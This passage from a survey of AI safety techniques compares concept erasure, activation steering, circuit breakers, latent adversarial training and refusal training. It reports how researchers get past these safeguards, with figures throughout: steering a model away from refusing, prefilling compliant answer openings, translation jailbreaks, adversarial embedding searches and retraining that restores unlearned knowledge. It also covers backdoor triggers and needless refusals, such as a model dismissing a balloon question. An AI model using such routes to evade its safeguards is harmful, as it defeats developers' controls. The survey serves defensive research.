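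A fixed rule can reach this limit only if it can pair each vector in one group with an equally common vector in the other and give both the same output. That is impossible if one group has two vectors that each occur half the time and the other has two that occur 90% and 10% of the time. For such cases, the paper proposes choosing some outputs at random, which in its experiments hid the concept but kept less than the limit allows.

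The method also needs the probability of every vector, which developers can only estimate for real activations. *LEACE* conjectures that stopping every nonlinear classifier from detecting the concept, without damaging the vectors, requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

### What the rest of the model does with erased activations

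Inside a language model, what matters is how erasure affects the remaining layers, which are not linear. *LEACE* tests their behaviour with *concept scrubbing*, which applies the projection at the input to every layer. The experiments removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from several models. For Meta's LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

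This is good evidence that the model relies on the linear information about parts of speech, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the concept. Parts of speech are also much broader than the targets developers usually want to remove, and *LEACE* calls for experiments with narrower concepts and direct tests of behaviour.

Whether erasure can be undone also depends on what is released. If a hospital publishes only the erased vectors, recipients can't undo the projection because they don't have the originals. But when a developer releases an open-weight model with a projection added to its code, users can restore the original model by deleting the projection.

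### Training an image generator away from a concept

Most image generators start from random noise and clean it up in steps. At each step a network looks at the unfinished picture and predicts the noise or, in some newer models, the direction in which the picture should change. The prompt shifts these predictions. *Erased Stable Diffusion* (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, reverses the shift for one concept. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give its training target as

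target = ε₀(x, ∅) − η × (ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x, ∅))

- **ε₀** is the noise that the original generator predicts.
- **x** is the unfinished picture.
- **c** is the concept's name, such as "Van Gogh", and **∅** is an empty prompt.
- **η** sets the strength of the erasure.

Suppose one number in the prediction is 2 with an empty prompt and 5 with "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the target is 2 − (5 − 2) = −1. ESD fine-tunes the generator until its predictions for "Van Gogh" are close to targets computed this way. A target of 2 would only remove the name's effect, whereas −1 pushes the picture away from the style. Eldan and Russinovich's formula for Harry Potter has the same form, but uses extra training on the novels where ESD uses the concept's name.

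*Unified Concept Editing* (UCE), a later method by Gandikota and colleagues, calculates the new weights directly instead of training them. It edits the matrices that carry information from the prompt into the image network. After the edit, the words for the erased concept produce the same values as a harmless substitute, and other prompts produce nearly the same values as before. Like MEMIT, UCE uses least squares to find the best compromise between these two aims.

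*Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods which edit this part of the network do not fit newer generators such as FLUX, which combine text and image differently.

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* that pushing "nudity" towards an empty prompt also disturbs "person". They instead train on pairs of pictures, such as a naked figure and the same figure clothed, to keep the rest of the scene intact.

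### Detection rates and image quality

According to Kim and colleagues, researchers developed methods that retrain the generator because safeguards that act only while it runs leave the knowledge in the weights, and attackers can bypass them. Even so, the usual test involves no attacker. Researchers give the generator ordinary prompts that call for the concept and count how often a classifier detects it in the pictures. They also check that harmless prompts still work. FID, the most common quality score, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and a lower score is better.

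Results for ESD vary greatly with the concept. On FLUX, Zhang, Jin and colleagues detected weapons and drugs in 78% of pictures after ESD, and characters such as Batman in 81%. The rate for art styles was only 4%, but the original generator's rate was 37%, so there was less to remove. With their own method, which switches off selected neurons, the rates were 43% for weapons and drugs, 10% for characters and 1% for art styles.

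A low detection rate also depends on users phrasing their prompts in the expected way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used ESD to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open-weight generator. Its FID rose only from 16.7 to 18.18, which suggests little harm to ordinary pictures. But an automated search for small changes to the prompts brought nudity back in 73.24% of cases. Training the generator against such prompts lowered this to 43.48% but raised the FID to 26.48. They recovered much of the image quality by adding harmless prompts to the training and by changing the text encoder instead of the image network.

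### How researchers recovered erased pictures

Some recovery tests use vectors in place of ordinary words. An image generator converts each word of a prompt into a vector, and a search can look for a new vector that makes the generator draw a chosen concept. Pham and other researchers showed in 2023 that such vectors could bring back concepts that several methods had supposedly erased, without changing the generator's weights.

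Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, then looked at where these vectors lie. After ESD, vectors close to the one for "Van Gogh" no longer produced his style, but many vectors further away still did. They conclude that ESD blocks a small region around the concept's name and leaves most other ways to generate it available.

Their alternative, which doesn't depend on the concept's name, is to fine-tune a copy of the generator to draw the concept, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original. In a small model that drew handwritten digits, this made the digit 0 harder to recover than training on its label did.

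The search for a vector uses example pictures of the concept, so some of what it recovers could come from those pictures. Running the same search on a generator trained without any Van Gogh paintings would show how much. Without that comparison, recovery is strong evidence that the erasure fails against this attacker, but weaker evidence about how much of the style remained in the weights.

The same problem affects tests that train the generator further. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested six erasure methods on two generators with different designs, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. The table shows how often a strict detector found nudity, averaged over the six methods.

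| Generator | After erasure | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 7.60% | 50.47% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 8.60% | 40.29% |

The rate rose in all twelve combinations of method and generator, so one badly designed method or one type of network is unlikely to explain the result. Some methods held up better than others on a particular generator. MACE, for example, ended at 20.00% on Stable Diffusion but 58.25% on FLUX.

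However, Tae and colleagues used the original, unerased generator to guide the training, and someone who has the original doesn't need to repair the erased copy. The training may also have retaught the concept instead of uncovering what was left of it. The results show that these methods don't make a generator resistant to retraining, but they aren't enough to tell whether the methods removed the concept or only suppressed it.

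In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a helpful reference by training one generator on all their pictures and another only on permitted pictures. They permitted 131 dog-related categories from ImageNet and treated the other 869 as forbidden, as a stand-in for unwanted content. A classifier recognised forbidden categories in 67% of the relevant pictures from the first generator and 2% of those from the second.

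Their own design learns from all the pictures but keeps the identity of forbidden objects in a separate set of weights, which the developer removes before use. It scored 0%, with an FID of 8.35, compared with 10.72 for training on permitted pictures only and 7.92 for training on everything. What the model learned about lighting and composition from forbidden pictures apparently remained useful. The design can't help with existing generators, or with concepts that nobody thought to forbid before training.

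### ELM: erasure in a language model

In 2024 Gandikota and other researchers adapted the idea behind ESD to language models with a method called *Erasure of Language Memory*, or ELM. It compares the original model's predictions in two contexts, one presenting the text as the work of an expert in the unwanted subject and the other as the work of a novice. The target for each possible next token is

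target probability ∝ p(token) × (p(token | novice) ÷ p(token | expert))^η

For example, suppose that the model has to say where the invented novelist was born, and that only three answers are possible.

| Answer | Original | As expert | As novice | Target, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trieste | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Milan | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

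For Trieste, 0.80 × 0.30 ÷ 0.90 is about 0.27. The other two answers each get 0.10 × 0.35 ÷ 0.05 = 0.70. Dividing each result by the total of 1.67 gives the last column. ELM fine-tunes a small set of added weights towards such targets on text about the subject, and towards the original model's predictions on other text. ELM also trains the model to continue fluently when a prompt mentions the erased subject. RMU doesn't include this training, and the model that Li and colleagues treated with an early version of RMU produced gibberish under attack.

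ELM therefore aims to imitate ignorance more closely than a model that breaks down does. But its target comes from the original model's prediction of how a novice would write, which may differ from what a model would write if it had never trained on the subject. In the example, the training makes Trieste less likely than Rome or Milan, whereas a model with no information about the novelist would not give Trieste a lower probability because it is the right answer.

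## Representation engineering, which steers a model through its activations

ELM uses the contrast between an expert's and a novice's text to set training targets. *Activation steering* also uses a contrast, but can change a model's behaviour without training. It takes the difference between the model's activations for two kinds of prompt and adds it to the activations while the model is answering.

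In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations at one layer. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the original model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

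Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) made steering part of a broader programme in *Representation Engineering*. They look for patterns of activations that track a concept such as honesty, without tracing individual neurons, and then try to control the model by changing those patterns. They warn that a pattern that detects a concept well may not be good for controlling it.

### Finding a direction and pushing along it

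Most steering methods assume that a concept corresponds to one direction in the space of activations. The simplest way to find that direction is the difference of means:

v = average of h(x) over texts with the concept − average of h(x) over texts without it

Here h(x) is the vector of activations for text x at a chosen layer. A developer can then use v in two ways:

- **Addition:** h′ = h + α × v. A positive α strengthens the concept, and a negative one weakens it.
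- **Projection:** h′ = h − ((h·v) ÷ ‖v‖²) × v. This removes everything h has along v, whether that is a little or a lot.

Suppose two texts about the invented novelist have the vectors (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average (3, 2). Two other texts have (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The direction v is the difference between the averages, (2, 1). A new question about her has the vector (5, 0), and its dot product with v, which measures how strongly the concept is present, is 10. Adding −1 × v gives (3, −1) and halves the dot product to 5. Projection gives (1, −2) and reduces it to 0.

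An unrelated question might start at (1, −2), where the dot product is already 0. Projection leaves it unchanged, but addition moves it to (−1, −3), with a dot product of −5. Adding the same vector everywhere can therefore disturb inputs unrelated to the target. Projection also gives the two groups of example texts the same average, so it meets the condition for linear guardedness at that layer, although LEACE would usually change the vectors less.

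A direction found in one model can work in another. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) computed a safety direction in language models from 1,000 pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted a man lying still on a city pavement with a bloodied corpse in the same place. They used harmless prompts to learn a mapping from a language model's activations to those of an image generator's text encoder, then added the mapped direction to the encoder's activations. This reduced unsafe images about as well as a direction computed in the generator itself from unsafe prompts.

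### The usual test

Researchers usually test whether steering changes the behaviour while the text stays fluent and relevant. Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings to GPT-2 XL, and at the best layer over 90% of its continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. They also steered OPT, an open-weight model from Meta, away from toxic language. Its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8, a large loss of fluency for a modest improvement. Both changes were much smaller on the newer Llama 3.

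Prompting OPT to be less toxic raised its toxicity to 0.200. But OPT was not trained to follow instructions, so this result is a weak test of prompting.

### AxBench: steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with its alternatives on the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2, both trained to follow instructions. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. A typical concept is "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", which the steered model must work into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

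Each method had 144 examples per concept to learn from, half with the concept and half without. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any criterion makes the overall score 0. For steering methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and used the best one on the other half.

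| Method | Average score, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which learns changes to activations at several places | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction by training | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
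| The direction-finding method from *Representation Engineering* | 0.127 |

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label the directions afterwards with the concepts they seem to represent.

Difference of means steered poorly even though it was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained the concept. It ranked a text with the concept above one without it 94.2% of the time, compared with 92.9% for asking a language model. This result justified Zou and colleagues' warning about detection and control. Wu and colleagues also found that stronger steering always made answers follow the instruction less well.

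Results from 2026 overturn part of this ranking. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes a model's activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained a small function at each layer to set the strength at each token, so that the steered activations would match those of a prompted model.

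On concepts from one layer of each model, their method beat prompting by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller Gemma and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger, but its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant. In a separate test with instructions about answer format, the best steering method beat prompting on two models and lost on two others. So prompting no longer beats all steering methods, but the simple difference of means still scores far lower, at 0.178 and 0.322 on the first test's two sets of concepts.

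Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, improved on ordinary steering by changing the activations for only a few prompt tokens and none of the model's answer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute the poor score of sparse autoencoders largely to bad labels. They relabelled the directions with the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but not its score for prompting. However, they tested only directions that matched a tag well, whereas AxBench chose its concepts without checking that steering would work on them.

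*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench's concepts come from sparse autoencoders and are often very narrow. A more serious limitation for removal is that AxBench tests whether a method can add a concept to an answer, and a method could do this well but still fail to keep the concept out when a user asks for it.

### Control without deletion

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes steering as attractive partly because it does not change the model's parameters, and Bao and colleagues praise steering vectors for being reversible. Both properties are defects when the goal is removal. If a developer steers M away from the novelist, the weights still contain her birthplace, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the steering, just as they could delete an added LEACE projection. The developer could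 build a constant vector into the weights, but someone who estimated the vector could subtract it.

Steering papers often don't specify who might want to recover the target. The researchers can reasonably reply that they were trying to control or understand a model and never promised to delete anything. Turner and colleagues wanted to elicit abilities that prompting doesn't, which is nearly the opposite of removal. Control may also be enough for a company that hosts its model, since users can't switch the steering off. The company can also adjust the steering's strength.

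The reply doesn't help a developer who releases the weights, and steering can also undo other people's safeguards. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that steering Llama 3 away from refusing raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 12.4% to 91.2%. The paper used steering as one of several attacks on its own method, which does change the weights.

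### Representation rerouting

The 2023 paper on representation engineering had already made the effect of steering permanent by fine-tuning a small set of added weights until the model's own activations matched the steered ones, then merging those weights into the model. *Representation rerouting*, the method in the 2024 paper, uses similar training to make the model's activations useless when the model starts to produce something harmful. Zou and colleagues compare this to a circuit breaker, and the method is often called that.

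They train on harmful text and on a retain set of ordinary conversations. At step t of T, the loss is

loss = α × (1 − t ÷ 2T) × max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x))) + α × (t ÷ 2T) × ‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖

- **x** is a harmful text and **y** is a text from the retain set.
- **h₀** and **h** are the activations before and during training, as in RMU's loss.
- **cos** is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
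- **α** sets the overall size of the loss.

Suppose the original vector for a harmful text is (3, 4). If training has moved it to (4, 3), the cosine is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, so the loss keeps moving the vector away from the original. At (4, −3) the cosine is 0 and the loss no longer moves it. The retain term has zero weight at the first step and the same weight as the rerouting term at the last.

Rerouting extends RMU, an unlearning method, into a defence against attacks. RMU's loss trains activations to match a fixed random vector, and rerouting replaces it with a cosine loss that only trains them to be at right angles to the original activations. When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss in their setting, training failed to converge, and the cosine loss was more stable than the alternatives they tested.

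A model that already refuses harmful requests is harder to train this way, because it seldom produces the activations that the method is meant to change. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the users' requests from many of the examples, leaving only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing.

The share of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama 3 fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack. The success rate of an attack that starts the model's answer with a few compliant words fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's conversation score hardly changed, going from 8.05 to 8.00. On Mistral, the average fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, whereas a model that other researchers had trained against one particular attack still averaged 31.7% and was clearly worse at conversation.

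These are large improvements in control, but Zou and colleagues write that the method removes models' "ability to produce harmful outputs", which their tests can't establish. None of the attacks fine-tuned the model. Their comparison with a detector also shows that a low success rate is weak evidence of what a model contains. The detector reads the activations and stops the answer if they look harmful, but it removes nothing from the model. In five of the tests on Mistral, it cut the average success rate from 80.6% to 14.3%, close to the 11.2% for rerouting. The attackers didn't know about the detector, so this result probably overstates how well it works.

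Schwinn (2024) gives a more direct reason for doubt in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. One of the original attacks replaces the words of a prompt with vectors chosen by an automated search, and it had succeeded only 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 after rerouting. Schwinn made a few simple changes to the search and raised the success rate against models with circuit breakers to 100%. The attack requires the model's weights, and Schwinn cautions that the result may not carry over to more realistic attacks. But Zou and colleagues' version searches only for vectors that make the model begin its answer by agreeing to help. If Schwinn's does the same, the harmful details that follow must come from the model.

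### Latent adversarial training

A developer can also use steering as a sparring partner. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, repeatedly look for the change in activations that would best bring the unwanted behaviour back, then train the model to behave well in spite of it:

1. For a prompt x, find the change δ, no longer than a set limit ε, that minimises the loss on the *unwanted* answer when the model runs with h(x) + δ.
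2. Keep δ in place, and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the *wanted* answer.

Latent adversarial training avoids guessing which prompts an attacker will write, because many different prompts may work by causing similar changes in the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues usually attacked four layers at once. On Llama 3, an attack that writes the start of the model's answer succeeded 13.5% of the time after refusal training and 6.8% after they added their method. The more robust model was also trained against changes to the input vectors, so the improvement can't all be attributed to latent adversarial training.

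They then tried to remove *backdoors*, which make a model behave harmfully when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In one of five models, a safety score for answers to triggered prompts rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with ordinary preference training and to 2.78 with latent adversarial training. Neither method used the trigger.

The unlearning tests best distinguish removal from suppression because they include further training. Sheshadri and colleagues used a form of gradient ascent to lower Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 62.5% to 37.4%. They then trained the model on two passages from the forget set up to 20 times, and its accuracy returned to 63.0%. Two passages can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

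With latent adversarial training, accuracy fell further, to 26.9%, but retraining brought it back to 55.4%. After RMU, the same retraining brought accuracy to 50.3%, or 43.0% if RMU included latent adversarial training. Across biology and cybersecurity, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy without latent adversarial training and 59.9% with it. The method makes recovery harder, but an attacker with two passages can still regain more than half of the lost accuracy. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that the method removes the parts of a model responsible for unwanted behaviour.

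## Refusal training, which changes what a model is willing to say

Latent adversarial training was an addition to refusal training, the method that companies typically use to stop their chatbots from helping with harmful requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training as two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs requests with good replies, including polite refusals, and trains the model to predict those replies. The second stage refines the model's behaviour with preferences or rewards.

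With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that NPO adapts for unlearning, the second stage minimises this loss over pairs of answers:

loss = average of log(1 + (r₋ ÷ r₊)^β)

Here r₊ is the preferred answer's current probability divided by its probability before this stage, and r₋ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. Suppose a user asks where the invented novelist was born, the preferred answer is a refusal, the rejected one is "She was born in Trieste", and β is 1. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the refusal's probability and halves the other answer's, the loss falls to 0.22. But it also falls, to 0.41, if the refusal's probability doubles and the other answer's doesn't change. A model can therefore lower the loss by changing which answer it prefers, without losing any knowledge.

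In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a second model scores them. The second model is trained on judgments from people or another AI system. Training then makes the first model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

The developer can also train the model on a written policy. OpenAI did this for its o1 and o3 models with a method called *deliberative alignment*:

1. Attach the relevant part of the policy to a request, and have a model reason about the policy before it answers.
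2. Record the reasoning and the answer, and use another model to discard examples with unsafe answers.
3. Remove the policy from the request, and train the model to produce the recorded reasoning and answer without it.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning.

Refusal training gives developers a much clearer target than capability unlearning does. A policy defines which answers are acceptable and a judge can check each one, so developers don't have to work out what a model that had never learned virology would write.

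### From flat refusals to safe completions

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show that an outright refusal can depend on wording. They gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the request began "Tell me how to". They blame training that focuses on the user's apparent intent rather than the content of the answer.

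For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI replaced the choice between complying and refusing with three options. The model can answer in full, give general guidance that leaves out dangerous details (a *safe completion*), or decline and suggest something else. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. An informative refusal can also score well, because the helpfulness score counts safer alternatives.

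OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to match. The test is now whether an answer would make it materially easier to cause harm, so a model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods.

On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in safety method, one with safe completion and the other with refusal training. Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The gain from safe completion is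 therefore mostly in helpfulness, although the safe-completion model's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that, like OpenAI's, tries to improve the content of safe answers. This approach relies on the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject instead of removing it, since the model needs a good deal of that knowledge to give a useful overview and omit the critical step.

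### One model with different permissions

Developers often want to keep that knowledge because people such as virologists and network defenders need it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the Daybreak Blue programme, which gives approved security workers fewer restrictions. On tasks that require a working demonstration of a software flaw, GPT-6 Astra's completion rate was 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The model that ordinary users have can therefore do this work but almost always doesn't. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal policy that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

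Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, released under two names. Mythos 5 was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, yet Anthropic states that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities", and attributes this to its safeguards. Because the underlying model is the same, the statement can at most be true of the service that customers use.

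### Tests of compliance and of needless refusal

In the usual threat model, the attacker is a user of a hosted model who can only write prompts. The attacker may try a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give.

*HarmBench* (2024) ran 18 automated attack methods against 33 models in a common framework, which made attacks and defences easier to compare. Its requests cover subjects such as cybercrime and chemical or biological harm, and some place the harmful aim within a realistic story, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). A language model trained to approximate human judgment decides whether each answer shows the harmful behaviour.

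An answer that avoids refusing may still be useless to the attacker. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, therefore score how much useful information it gives. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula as

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

- **r** is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't.
- **s** rates how specific the answer is, from 1 to 5.
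- **c** rates how convincing it is, from 1 to 5.

An answer with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 0.625. Souly and colleagues found that earlier graders greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because prompts that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable.

Nguyen and colleagues show that an attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the grader. They tried eight attacks on three open-weight models, including translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The translation attack had a 96.0% success rate under a simple grader that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When a language model graded the answers using the StrongREJECT criteria, the rate was 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers just translated the request back into English.

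The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful questions 100 times, without any jailbreak. For half of the questions, at least one answer counted as compliance under the StrongREJECT criteria. They take this as a sign that refusal training makes harmful answers improbable but not impossible. But grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would flag about 63% of the questions after grading 100 answers to each, even if every answer were harmless.

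A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on these tests. *XSTest* (2023) therefore measures how often models refuse safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. One version of Llama 2 dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". *XSTest* attributes such mistakes to oversensitivity to particular words.

Needless refusals had become rare by 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model refused 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects and that its answers to harmful requests were harmless 96.34% of the time. With the added instructions from Anthropic's consumer product, the share of harmless answers to harmful requests rose to 98.54%, but needless refusals also rose, to 0.47%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a larger trade-off when it tested Astra with its safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests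 that it should have refused, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests that it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

None of these tests can distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that refuses to share it. The StrongREJECT formula, for example, gives any refusal a score of zero, whether or not the model has the knowledge.

### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

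In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined how safety training had changed Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and, at each token, compared the safety-trained model's predictions with those of the same model before that training. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the two models' predictions were much the same.

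For example, suppose the original model has a 0.5 probability of starting a harmful answer and a 0.4 probability of completing it once started. The probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0004. The model would then seem very safe to anyone who asked the question and read the reply. But if something other than the model supplies the opening, the model still completes the answer with probability 0.4.

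The opening words of a reply can also prevent harmful answers. The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model trained only to predict text can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making the first few words of a refusal more probable.

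Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training stops there. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one.

Qi and colleagues tested this explanation by training Llama 2 on the examples that were missing. Each of 256 examples had a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately, and the rest of the time to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

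| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a jailbreak (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied settings for choosing tokens (the 330 requests) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence at later tokens also rose. On ordinary requests, the model's win rate against a fixed reference model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. These results are good evidence that the missing examples caused much of the weakness. The training taught the model to stop at more points in an answer, but the results don't show that it lost any knowledge.

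Qi and colleagues studied small models from 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. It proposes that a model write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers, which spreads the effect of training over the assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through harmful answers. A linear classifier could recognise the harm from the activations at that marker, and the signal became clearer as the answers got longer. So a model that has stopped refusing may still have the information it needs to refuse.

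### Refusal as one layer of a deployed system

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) listed the company's protections against misuse as trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model, and later detection and disruption of abuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals have to work together with the other layers:

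- Classifiers read Astra's activations in higher-risk uses. If an answer looks harmful, the system pauses it while a second check decides whether to block it.
- Other monitors scan each conversation for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.
- OpenAI reviews suspicious accounts, and can restrict or ban them.

Anthropic protects Opus 5 in a similar way. A classifier screens the model's activations in all traffic for signs of harmful cybersecurity work and passes suspicious exchanges to a language model, which helps decide whether to block them. This kind of screening depends on the model representing the dangerous subject recognisably, which concept erasure is meant to prevent.

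The classifiers make mistakes. Fable 5 switches to a less capable model when a classifier flags a biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that reduced these switches by about 85%. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose to keep blocking some harmless cybersecurity requests because the model was more capable.

Both companies also filter their training data. Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and classifying text, and OpenAI mentions reducing personal information. Neither OpenAI's list of protections against misuse nor Anthropic's list of protections for chemical and biological weapons includes unlearning, though either company may use methods it doesn't list. Anthropic did try to reduce an ability itself, in this case cybersecurity, when training Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it "experimented with efforts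 to differentially reduce these capabilities".

### Whether unwillingness is enough

The case against using refusals to remove a dangerous capability has four premises:

1. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model.
2. People who want the knowledge can get past the refusals.
3. Those who get past them can do serious harm.
4. Another method would remove the knowledge at an acceptable cost.

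If all four are true, the developer should use the other method. The evidence for the first is strong. Qi and colleagues found that predictions late in a harmful answer hardly changed, and Daybreak Blue would not work if Astra had lost its skills.

Whether people can get past refusals depends on their access to the model. Light further training or a change to the activations can undo refusals in an open-weight model. Users who can only write prompts have a harder task, but OpenAI thinks every model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. In its own searches, OpenAI found new ways to get Astra to help with attacks on software, and then tried to block these methods. Outside testers had less success with Opus 5 and its safeguards. One company spent about 100 hours and completed one prohibited task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect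 to work widely.

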